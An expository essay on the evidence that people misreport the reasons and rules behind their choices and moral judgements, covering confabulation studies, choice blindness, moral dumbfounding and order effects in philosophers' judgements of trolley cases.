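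Random guessing is a low standard, however. Across the three studies, about 39% of participants correctly named the method that best fit their choices. The full weighted sum was the best-fitting method for about 40%, so the overall score would have been about the same if every participant had denied using a shortcut.

The answers did contain some information about individuals. People whose choices fitted a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people whose choices did not. Participants were also slightly more accurate than observers, though in the study of films this advantage was not statistically significant on one of the researchers' measures. None of this surprised the decision scientists, who had predicted on average that 36% of people choosing homes would get the method right.

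The low scores may partly reflect how hard it is to tell the methods apart. For example, someone who always rents the larger home might consider how much larger it is, or only which one is larger. These count as different methods, but both lead to the same choice unless the person slips. The model can distinguish them only by whether slips are more common when the homes are close in size. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so for many of them a correct answer depended on a distinction that hardly affected their choices. There is therefore better evidence that people know their weights than that they know their methods, but the low scores may not mean that people are unaware of their methods.

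### From rented homes to other choices

Morris and colleagues are cautious about generalising their results, since most choices in life do not come with a table of attributes. Participants saw a table of the nine attributes that could matter, and the later questions listed the same nine, so nobody had to work out unaided that traffic noise had put them off a home. The researchers think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that nobody has spelled out for them.

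The low stakes could have made people's reports more accurate or less. People may use simpler rules when little depends on the choice, and simple rules are probably easier to report. But people may also notice less of what they are doing. Repetition could also have had either effect, since making 100 similar choices gives people plenty of practice at noticing their own rule but can also turn the task into a habit.

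The researchers also excluded people who failed the comprehension questions, gave contradictory answers, or admitted to paying little attention. This removed between 16% and 22% of those recruited for the three studies of choosers. The exclusions were sensible for a study of what people can know about themselves, but a survey of the public would include such people, so its stated weights might well be less accurate.

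The participants described choices they had just made, so the results do not show that people can say in advance how they will choose, which is closer to writing a rule for a machine to apply to new cases. The choices also concerned only the participants' own comfort or entertainment. Morris and colleagues note that in choices about other people, someone may prefer not to know about a bias, or may know about it and not want to admit it.

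### Differences between people

Accuracy varied widely around the averages in the studies of homes and films, with some people describing their choices almost perfectly and others doing worse than chance. Some of this variation must be noise, because a correlation over nine attributes is an unreliable measure of one person's accuracy. Nobody repeated the test to see whether the same people did well again. Factors such as how well the model fitted and how well people had understood the questions explained no more than about a quarter of the variation.

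They also tested participants' attention and reasoning ability, among many other things, and measured how much insight people thought they had into themselves. None of these measures reliably predicted accuracy. People who feel that they know their own minds well are apparently no better at reporting their weights than people who don't. Demographics didn't reliably predict accuracy in the four school studies either. Higher income was associated with greater accuracy in one study and a university degree in another, but neither result held across all four.

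A group's reports may be good on the whole, but there is no known way to identify the people whose reports are wrong from their characteristics or how confident they sound. For someone who wants to use stated weights, this is a bigger problem than the average error. The available test is to fit a rule to enough of a person's choices and compare it with what they said, but the builder could then use the fitted rule instead.

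## Why people give reasons that did not cause their choices

Someone who explains an ordinary choice has no list of attributes to consult, unlike the people who chose between homes or between films. They have to work out which of many possible influences mattered, and they may confabulate, which is psychologists' term for sincerely naming something that had no influence.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the best-known evidence that people give reasons that did not cause their choices in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people may have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, and that even correct explanations do not come from introspection. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, but it still matters to anyone who asks people for their decision rules.

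### Stockings, detergent and a noisy film

In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have had an effect.

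In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. One pair was "ocean" and "moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make people more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the share of people who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, for example, or that their mother used it.

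People also reported influences that had no effect. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The experiments therefore show that such errors are easy to produce, but not how common they are in everyday choices.

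### The comparison with outsiders

To show where people's explanations come from, and not just that they can be mistaken, Nisbett and Wilson relied on a study by Nisbett and Bellows. Women in the study read the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how the facts had influenced each rating.

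The researchers measured the true effect of a fact by comparing the average ratings of readers who were told it with those of readers who were not. They also asked observers, who never saw a file, how each fact would influence them. For instance, an observer might be asked how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

| Quality rated | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' predictions |
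|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Readers were accurate only about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials ought to count. Observers were just as accurate about intelligence, and their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the true effects.

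Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by drawing on shared beliefs about what usually causes what. Their evidence is that people often misreport what influenced them, even seconds afterwards, and that outsiders who know only the general situation give much the same explanations, including the same wrong ones. Since the shared beliefs are sometimes right, Nisbett and Wilson conclude that they can also explain the correct reports, without any need for introspection.

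"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. That check uses private information, but it doesn't require him to observe what caused his enjoyment.

Critics have questioned each step of the argument: whether the researchers identified the right causes, whether people could have known the answers to the questions, and whether agreement with outsiders shows that both groups reason the same way.

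### Whether position was the cause

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) set out four requirements for a fair test of what people are aware of. The results should not depend on outside pressures such as a wish to look sensible, and the questions should concern information relevant to the choice. The test should take place during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards, and it should give people the cues they need in order to remember.

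Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking experiment fails on relevance. Most people examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose they compared each pair with the one before and switched to the new pair if it was no worse. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead them to choose the last pair on the right. Position would affect the choice only by setting the order of inspection, while the decision would depend on a judgement of quality. A person who used this rule could truthfully cite quality and deny that position mattered. Newell and Shanks compare this person to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

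This explanation is plausible but unproven. If everyone had followed the rule without error, nobody would have chosen the pair on the far left. The interviewers also never asked people whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have recognised this as what they did.

Even if the explanation is right, people's answers were not fully accurate. The true reason would have been something like "the last pair was no worse than the others", so anyone who said that the chosen pair was better cited a difference that did not exist. The experiment is weak evidence that people are unaware of their decision rules, but stronger evidence that they will give a reason for their choice when the options do not differ.

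A different problem with the word-pair experiment is that we can't tell whose answers depended on the pair they had learned. About 10% of people gave the expected answer without having learned the relevant pair, and 20% did so after learning it. So roughly half of the people who learned the pair and gave the answer would probably have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could have been the whole explanation.

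When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports did not match the actual effects. For some of the eight answers, nobody reported an influence. For others, far more people reported one than were estimated to have been influenced, in one case more than twice as many.

### Whether people could have known the answer

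Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in such a way that people could not observe them. In these experiments, a cause is a difference between the average responses of two groups, and each participant belongs to only one group. The woman who read about the spilled coffee never rated the same applicant without it, so she had no comparison to remember. To say how much the coffee had changed her rating, she had to imagine the rating she would otherwise have given.

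*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives a general account of when to trust what people say about their own thinking. In their model, people can report information they attended to, either while it is still in short-term memory or later if a good cue helps them retrieve it. They cannot report information they never attended to, such as the steps by which they recognised a familiar face. When asked for such information, people infer an answer, which can look like a report from memory.

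Some of the questions Nisbett and Wilson discuss did encourage people to infer causes. In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks. The researchers told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations and trembling, which are also symptoms of fear. These people tolerated four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. An interviewer then told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why they thought that was. A typical participant guessed that he had got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Only three of the 12 people interviewed reported blaming the pill.

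Ericsson and Simon doubt that asking people to explain why they differed from others directs them to their memories, because they had not thought about that difference while taking the shocks. Questions about how they would have reacted in other circumstances have the same problem. It would be better to ask them what went through their minds as the shocks grew stronger.

Ericsson and Simon also object that many of the questions came too late. This objection applies less to the stocking experiment, because the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice.

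Practice can also make people less able to report how they reached an answer. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people learned pairs of words more easily because they had already learned other words that linked them. Most could report using a linking word. After ten extra rounds of practice, significantly fewer reported using one, presumably because they now recalled the answer directly. People who have made the same kind of decision for years may therefore have less to report about it than beginners do, even though they decide better.

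The two sides agree more than it first appears about what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, how they evaluate things, what they plan to do, and some of the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that this is almost exactly the information their model treats as reportable. On either view, someone choosing between two kidney patients could truthfully say, "I compared the years of life, and A had more." It is less clear whether they could also report how much weight they give to a year of life. A weight may shape every choice a person makes without appearing as a thought, and the person would then have to work it out afterwards.

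### Whether agreement shows a common source

An accurate reader and an accurate observer may have reached the same answer in different ways, just as two people may agree that it is raining because one has looked out of the window and the other has read the forecast. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes a related objection, that similarity between the two groups is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own processes. The results for intelligence are therefore weak evidence about such access, since readers with perfect introspection would also have agreed with well-informed observers.

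The results for liking are better evidence that the two groups' answers had a shared source, because the groups agreed with each other but were wrong. In the same way, identical wrong answers on two exam papers are better evidence of copying than identical correct ones.

However, the correlations compare group averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, and each reader correctly reports how it affected her. The average effect and the average reported effect are then both zero. Observers who predict that the coffee makes no difference will match both averages, even though they are wrong about every reader.

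Each correlation also rests on only five points, one for each fact. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.94 to 0.79, so the finding that readers' reports about liking had no relation to the truth is much less certain than it sounds.

Smith and Miller reanalysed the study and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own processes. They also objected that no result could refute Nisbett and Wilson's claim. This objection is only partly fair, because Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing whether people report more accurately than observers who know only the general situation.

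People have since passed that test. Newell and Shanks cite several studies from the 1980s in which people explained or predicted their own responses better than observers could. In the 2025 studies of homes and films, the people who chose also did better than the observers. This does not completely settle the matter because, as Nisbett and Wilson recognised, private memories could also explain the advantage.

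### What the critics leave standing

Nisbett and Wilson conceded some of the weaknesses themselves. The factors they studied may often have been only part of the cause, so participants could have been right that something else mattered more. To avoid looking foolish, some people may have denied that position influenced them. No one had tested whether people would do better if researchers told them in advance to watch their own thinking, or coached them to do it. The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* reports that Wilson accepted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

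People can explain their choices fluently even when their explanations are wrong, and the errors follow a pattern. People tend to credit causes that are noticeable and sound sensible, and to overlook causes that seem implausible or are hard to notice, such as the order of the options, the object they judged just before, or somebody's failure to smile. According to Nisbett and Wilson, reports will be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to bring to mind, and few other plausible causes are available.

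It is unclear how far this pattern extends to choices people make for good reasons. A philosophical commentary published alongside Newell and Shanks' article calls the stocking experiment a virtual invitation to confabulate, because there was no good reason to prefer any pair. It argues that judging introspection by such cases is like judging colour vision in dim light. The comparison is fair, but the commentary accepts that a test using choices made for good reasons would be hard to design, since the researcher would need to know a person's real reason without relying on the person's own account.

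Newell and Shanks draw a much stronger conclusion, that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decision making in the areas they review. Several commentators disagree. Sher and Winkielman (2014) think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that some processes influence behaviour without people being able to report them. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accept that nobody has established that an intelligent unconscious exists, but they do not accept that unconscious influences can be ruled out. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome the stricter methods but reject the general scepticism.

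People can overlook influences on their choices, so someone building a machine will find different mistakes in the rules people state and the rules fitted to their choices. If people slightly favour whichever kidney patient appears on the right of the screen, they will almost certainly leave this out of their stated rule. A model fitted to their choices can detect it if the researcher varied the patients' positions and included position in the model. This omission is welcome, because hardly anyone would want a hospital to allocate kidneys by position on a screen. But people could also overlook an influence that they would endorse, and then their stated rule would lack something it should contain.

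### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remark in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. The same group had already devised a way to avoid the dispute over what causes a choice. They secretly replace the option a person chose with one the person rejected. If the person then explains why they chose the replacement, the explanation cannot be a correct account of the original choice, whatever its cause.

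*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

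Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Some said only later that something had seemed odd, and counting these suspicions raised the figure to at most 26%. The lower figure may leave out swaps that people noticed but were too polite or unsure to mention, and the higher one may include suspicions that arose only once the interviewer started asking. Even by the higher figure, participants missed about three quarters of the swaps.

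Most of the time, participants explained the choice they had not made. Some cited features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. The researchers found no clear difference between these explanations and those for real choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were. The similarity may mean that people produce both kinds of explanation in the same way, but it doesn't prove it, because true and invented statements can sound alike.

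This failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped is called choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg looked for it in moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with moral statements on a paper questionnaire. Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. As the participants turned the pages, a concealed slip of paper replaced two of the statements with versions that meant the opposite, but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

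The interviewer then asked participants to read several of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. The researchers recorded corrections participants made on the spot and suspicions they expressed afterwards. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of the position they had marked a few minutes earlier.

The 69% figure does not mean that 69% of people lack stable moral views. Someone who missed one reversal may have caught the other. People may also have read the altered sentence carelessly, or assumed they had misunderstood it the first time and marked the wrong end of the scale. Still, the arguments they gave for the reversed position were not the reasons for their original rating.

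An older study that Nisbett and Wilson describe had a similar result without tricking participants about their answers. Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later, in a group discussion, a confederate used prepared arguments to change many of the students' minds about busing. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that their accuracy would be checked. Students who had favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it. Students in the control group remembered their opinions accurately.

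People in these experiments may have had real reasons for their original choices, even if they didn't notice the swap. To notice it, they had to remember what they had chosen and compare it with what was now in front of them, and they could fail at either step even if they had chosen for a good reason.

Suppose someone gives a kidney to patient A because A would gain more years of life. An experimenter swaps the records, and the person, not noticing, defends giving the kidney to B by saying that B had waited longest. That explanation is false, but if the person chooses the patient with more years to gain in the next 40 pairs, they plainly have a rule based on years of life. Only repeated choices can show whether a person had a stable reason, because people with or without one could miss a single swap.

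Researchers often ask people for a reason to check whether their answer was considered. Because of choice blindness, a good reason given afterwards is weak evidence that the recorded answer was what the person meant. The same problem applies to people who rate the outputs of language models.

### Four accounts of how people explain themselves

In the simplest account, direct access, people can observe at least some of the process that produces a choice and describe what they observed. In this account, they give wrong reasons when they remember the process poorly, lack the words to describe it, or are asked about parts of it that they could not observe.

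A rival account holds that people infer their reasons much as an outsider would. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s and 1970s that people often learn their own attitudes by noticing how they behave. Alison Gopnik, who studies children's thinking, pointed out that young children make similar mistakes about what they believed a moment ago and what other people believe. She argued that both kinds of judgement depend on a theory of how minds work, which adults apply to themselves so quickly that it feels like direct observation. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people interpret themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others, but with extra evidence, such as their inner speech and mental images.

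Morris, lead author on the studies of homes and films, proposes a third possibility in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025). In a well-known experiment, people absorbed in a visual task fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though anyone who attends to the gorilla can see it. Morris suggests that people often miss steps in their own thinking for the same reason, because their attention is elsewhere, and calls this internal inattentional blindness.

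Morris gives the example of a person who estimates how common murders are by trying to think of cases and noticing how easily they come to mind. The person might be unaware of doing this, but could become aware of it by paying attention. They would perhaps notice that they were trying to think of cases, but probably not how memory retrieves them. Morris leaves open whether people are unconscious of the steps they miss, or are dimly aware of them and forget.

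The philosopher Richard Moran argues that some self-reports are not descriptions. If a friend asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather rather than examine your mind. Similarly, when someone asks why you gave the kidney to A, you may think about what counts in favour of A and answer, "Because she has more life to gain." You are then endorsing a reason, which others can hold you to, but which may or may not have caused your choice.

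The four accounts lead to different expectations about observers, training and later choices.

| Account | Observers who see the same choices | Training | Later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Less accurate than the person, especially if the person's rule is unusual | Mainly improves how well people remember and describe what they observed | Match the stated rule unless the person starts to decide differently |
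| Inference | As accurate as the person, unless the person has extra evidence | Watching one's own mind adds little; keeping records of one's choices helps more | Match the stated rule only if the inference was correct |
| Internal inattentional blindness | Less accurate if the person attended to how they were choosing; otherwise about as accurate | Reveals steps that people previously missed | Match the stated rule if the person noticed the steps that mattered |
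| Commitment | Possibly better at identifying causes, but unable to commit the person to a reason | Thinking harder about reasons helps; observing one's thoughts does not | Match the stated rule as far as the person keeps to it |

The studies of homes and films count against the simplest version of inference, in which people can use only their visible choices and common belief. They do not rule out Carruthers's version, because a person who had muttered "too much traffic" under their breath would have evidence that observers lacked. The results also fit internal inattentional blindness, since the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. The comparison has little bearing on Moran's account, which explains why people are entitled to speak for themselves. That entitlement does not depend on their being better than observers at identifying causes.

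Training would be a better way to distinguish between the accounts. Morris finds much indirect evidence, but very little direct evidence, that training can make people aware of processes they had missed. For instance, cognitive behavioural therapy assumes that patients can learn to notice automatic thoughts that influence their feelings and choices, and patients often report noticing them. But a patient might instead learn the therapist's theory and apply it to themselves, as the inference account would suggest.

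An experiment could randomly assign some people to attention training, collect enough choices to fit a rule to each person, and test whether the trained group reported their rules more accurately. Observers would also have to see both groups' choices, to check whether the training had only made people's rules simpler and easier to guess. This is a risk because Ericsson and Simon conclude that asking people to report information they would not normally attend to can change how they think.

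There is good evidence that people can follow a rule once they have stated it, at least for a short time. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people sorted illustrated cards and stated the rule they were using each time. They followed their stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But the rules were simple, and people acted on them immediately. The result does not show that someone who says today that waiting counts half as much as years of life will choose that way next month, or that they chose that way last month.

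If the rules people state are commitments, as in Moran's account, a mismatch with their past choices does not make those statements false. They may express how people want a machine to decide. That could explain why so many of the kidney interviewees confused their own method with the policy they would recommend.

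## Moral judgements whose principles people cannot state

As with ordinary choices, a person may judge one act worse than another and then have to work out which differences between the acts mattered.

### Three principles in eighteen pairs of cases

Researchers must show that people's judgements follow a moral principle before they can test whether people can state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this for three principles, using pairs of short stories that differed in only one respect. The action principle is that causing harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen. The intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, is that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The contact principle is that harm is worse if the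 person causing it touches the victim.

In several of the stories, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar. This kills the man but slows the boxcar and saves the five. Three other stories each change one detail.

| Case | What changes | Principle | Average rating compared with Evan's |
|---|---|---|---|
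| Jeff | The man is about to drop off the footbridge, and Jeff does not pull the lever that would prevent it | Action | 0.70 points more permissible |
| Dennis | The lever diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it there | Intention | 0.50 points more permissible |
| Frank | Frank pushes the man | Contact | 1.07 points less permissible |

Volunteers on a website rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The 332 people in the analysis each read 32 stories, which included six pairs for each principle. The average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

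The researchers then showed each person up to five pairs of stories in which that person's ratings had followed one of the principles. They reminded the person which act he or she had rated more permissible and asked why. They counted an answer as sufficient if it named a real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, even if it was not the difference the researchers had in mind. Of the sufficient answers, 95% relied on the intended principle.

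| Content of the answer | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A reason that did not fit the person's own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| A denial that the two acts differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Facts that were not in the story, or a claim to have made a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

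These are shares of 526 answers, not of people, and one answer could fall into several rows. They probably overstate how well people could state their moral principles if simply asked, because participants saw the two stories side by side and only had to spot the difference. A sufficient answer also doesn't show that the person consciously used the principle when judging, since they might have worked it out during the comparison. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

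Some of the failures may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Ratings are noisy, so some people must have rated one story higher by accident and then been asked to explain a difference that no principle had produced. For them, an explanation such as "I clicked the wrong button" would be true. But accidents should be about equally common for all three principles, whereas these explanations followed 9% of the judgements on intention and contact pairs and 5% on action pairs. The size of the effects also can't explain why people did so much worse on intention than on contact, because the two principles shifted ratings by almost the same amount on average across their six pairs, a little under half a point.

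### Why the answer differs by principle

Everyday language distinguishes killing someone from letting them die, so people already have words for the action principle. Physical contact is also easy to notice when the stories are side by side. To find the intention principle, a person has to ask what the death contributes to the plan. If the man on the footbridge vanished, Evan's plan would fail, while Dennis's would still save the five. Neither story draws attention to this difference. Cushman and colleagues suggest that the facts behind the intention principle are less noticeable than physical contact, though they did not test this.

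People often identified the contact principle and then rejected it. One participant wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". It would be odd to reason deliberately from a principle and disown it minutes later, so Cushman and colleagues think it more likely that contact influenced the judgements without conscious reasoning, and that people noticed its influence only when they compared the stories.

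Cushman and Young (2011) found that the differences between action and omission, and between means and side effect, affect how people represent events even when those events have no moral content. They present evidence that the two patterns in moral judgement come from these non-moral representations. If so, someone who searches their moral beliefs for the reason they judged Evan and Dennis differently may not find it, because the difference arose earlier, in how they understood what each man did.

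Someone specifying a machine's judgements would need to treat the three results differently. They could ask people about action and omission and usually get a usable answer. Most people, however, would not mention the distinction between means and side effects, even though it affects their verdicts. A model fitted to people's verdicts would include physical contact as a factor, and many of those people would want it removed once they saw it.

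### Judgements with no reasons left

Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people keep a moral judgement while admitting that they have no reason for it. The term comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). Its best-known story concerns a brother and sister, both college students, who have sex once while travelling, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked students whether this was OK and argued against each reason they gave for condemning it, pointing out, for instance, that the risk of inbred children did not apply because the siblings had used contraception.

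Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the study had 31 participants, all undergraduates at one American university. At first 20% of them said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the 68% who still condemned it said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that most students did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that the pair would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

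The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the original standard. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their earlier reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

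A third study, of 53 students, looked for people who truly had no reason to object. Fourteen believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Ten of them had no objection. Of the other four, one changed her verdict in an interview, one gave up the principle about harm, and one explained that he had been describing society's view instead of his own. Only one kept condemning the act and could not resolve the contradiction.

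One in 53 is far lower than 68%, but the two figures measure different things. The later study shows that hardly anyone lacked a reason they believed in. It does not show that those reasons produced the judgements, because the students answered the questions about harm four weeks after giving their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues allow that people may infer harm from wrongness. In that case, a person would sincerely believe "it will damage their relationship" because they had already condemned the act.

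The behaviour seems easy to reproduce, since the second group of students showed the same outward signs as the first. But *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of Limerick, describes the direct evidence for dumbfounding as limited to the single study from 2000. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also explain the effect through people's reasons.

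Cushman and colleagues point out that dumbfounding, even where it is genuine, concerns a different question from theirs. A student who cannot say why sex between siblings is wrong can still state the rule that it is wrong, which fits the verdict perfectly. Most of the people who judged Evan more harshly than Dennis could not even state the rule. This is the bigger obstacle for a builder, who can program a rule without a justification but needs someone to state the rule first.

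### Philosophers who know the principle

Moral philosophers can state the doctrine of double effect, and many have taught it. Researchers have tested whether philosophers' judgements of cases follow the principles they hold by changing the order in which they see the cases. The order should make no difference to someone who applies a fixed principle.

For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair, someone saves five people from a boxcar either by pushing a man in front of it (Push) or by diverting it onto a side track where it kills one person (Switch). People who saw Push first tended to judge the two acts equally bad, while those who saw Switch first more often accepted Switch and condemned Push. The order affected philosophers about as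 much as it affected everyone else.

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test three years later with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. This time half the participants saw a case called Drop instead of Push. In Drop, as in Evan's case, a lever drops the victim, so nobody touches him. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. This 1-point change was larger than the 0.8-point gap between the overall averages for Drop and Switch, which differ in whether the death is a means or a side effect.

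Philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise in them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected by the order than other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The researchers also told half of all participants to think about arguments on both sides and about variants of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long and were less likely to rate the two acts equally, but the order affected them just as much.

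Order affects some judgements more than others. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that it changes only judgements of acts that people normally accept, and only when an act they reject comes immediately before. The later study of philosophers largely fits this pattern, since the rating of Switch moved by one point and the rating of Push by 0.3. But the smaller shift was also statistically significant, so the 2012 claim seems too strong.

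### Principles endorsed after the verdict

At the end of the study reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), participants said whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first chose "worse", as the doctrine of double effect holds, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The study also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether two people who behave identically are equally to blame if only one of them happens to cause harm. Double effect was endorsed by 70% of philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encouraged people to treat the cases differently, and by 28% of those who saw both in the opposite order. Among those with a doctorate and at least competence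 in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to match. The larger study gave this little support. In it, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, and the margin of error excludes an effect as large as the one in 2012. However, the later study differed in several ways, including the instructions to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original and did not know of the earlier research, which was too few to settle whether the first result was real.

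The later study found some evidence that people choose principles to fit their verdicts. Among participants without philosophy degrees, 60% of those who had seen Push endorsed double effect, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. Both cases involve killing someone as a means, but they differ in physical contact, which has no bearing on the doctrine. It seems that contact made the act feel worse, and some people then accepted the doctrine as an explanation. For philosophers, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. If a builder asked these people for their principles, some would sincerely cite double effect to explain a reaction that contact had helped to cause.

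Two commenters on Schwitzgebel's post offered more charitable readings. Sam Rickless suggested that order may change which features people notice. After Push, flipping a switch may look like another way of killing someone, while on its own it may look like steering an existing danger elsewhere. Jeremy Pierce objected that looking for a principle that fits one's judgements is the proper way to do moral theory, not a fault. Philosophers who adjust principles and judgements to each other call the method reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is the influence of question order on the principles, since the philosophers themselves would not accept it as a reason to endorse or reject a doctrine.

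### A tacit rule, like grammar

To say that people cannot state the principle behind a moral judgement is to assume that there is one. Grammar is the best model for a rule that people follow but cannot state. English speakers say "a lovely old wooden box" and find "a wooden old lovely box" wrong, but few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. In both cases, the principles that match people's judgements might go far beyond anything those people could state.

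John Mikhail, a legal scholar, developed the comparison into a psychological theory. As Cushman and colleagues summarise it, a single mechanism analyses an act's causes and intentions, much as the mind analyses the structure of a sentence, and produces a moral verdict from that analysis. The person is aware of the verdict but not the steps that led to it.

Mikhail also co-wrote *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which used a large online sample to test whether people's moral judgements fit the doctrine of double effect. The judgements fitted the doctrine and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. People might share a tacit rule, or they might understand actions and intentions in similar ways everywhere, as Cushman and Young's findings suggest, without having a separate moral grammar.

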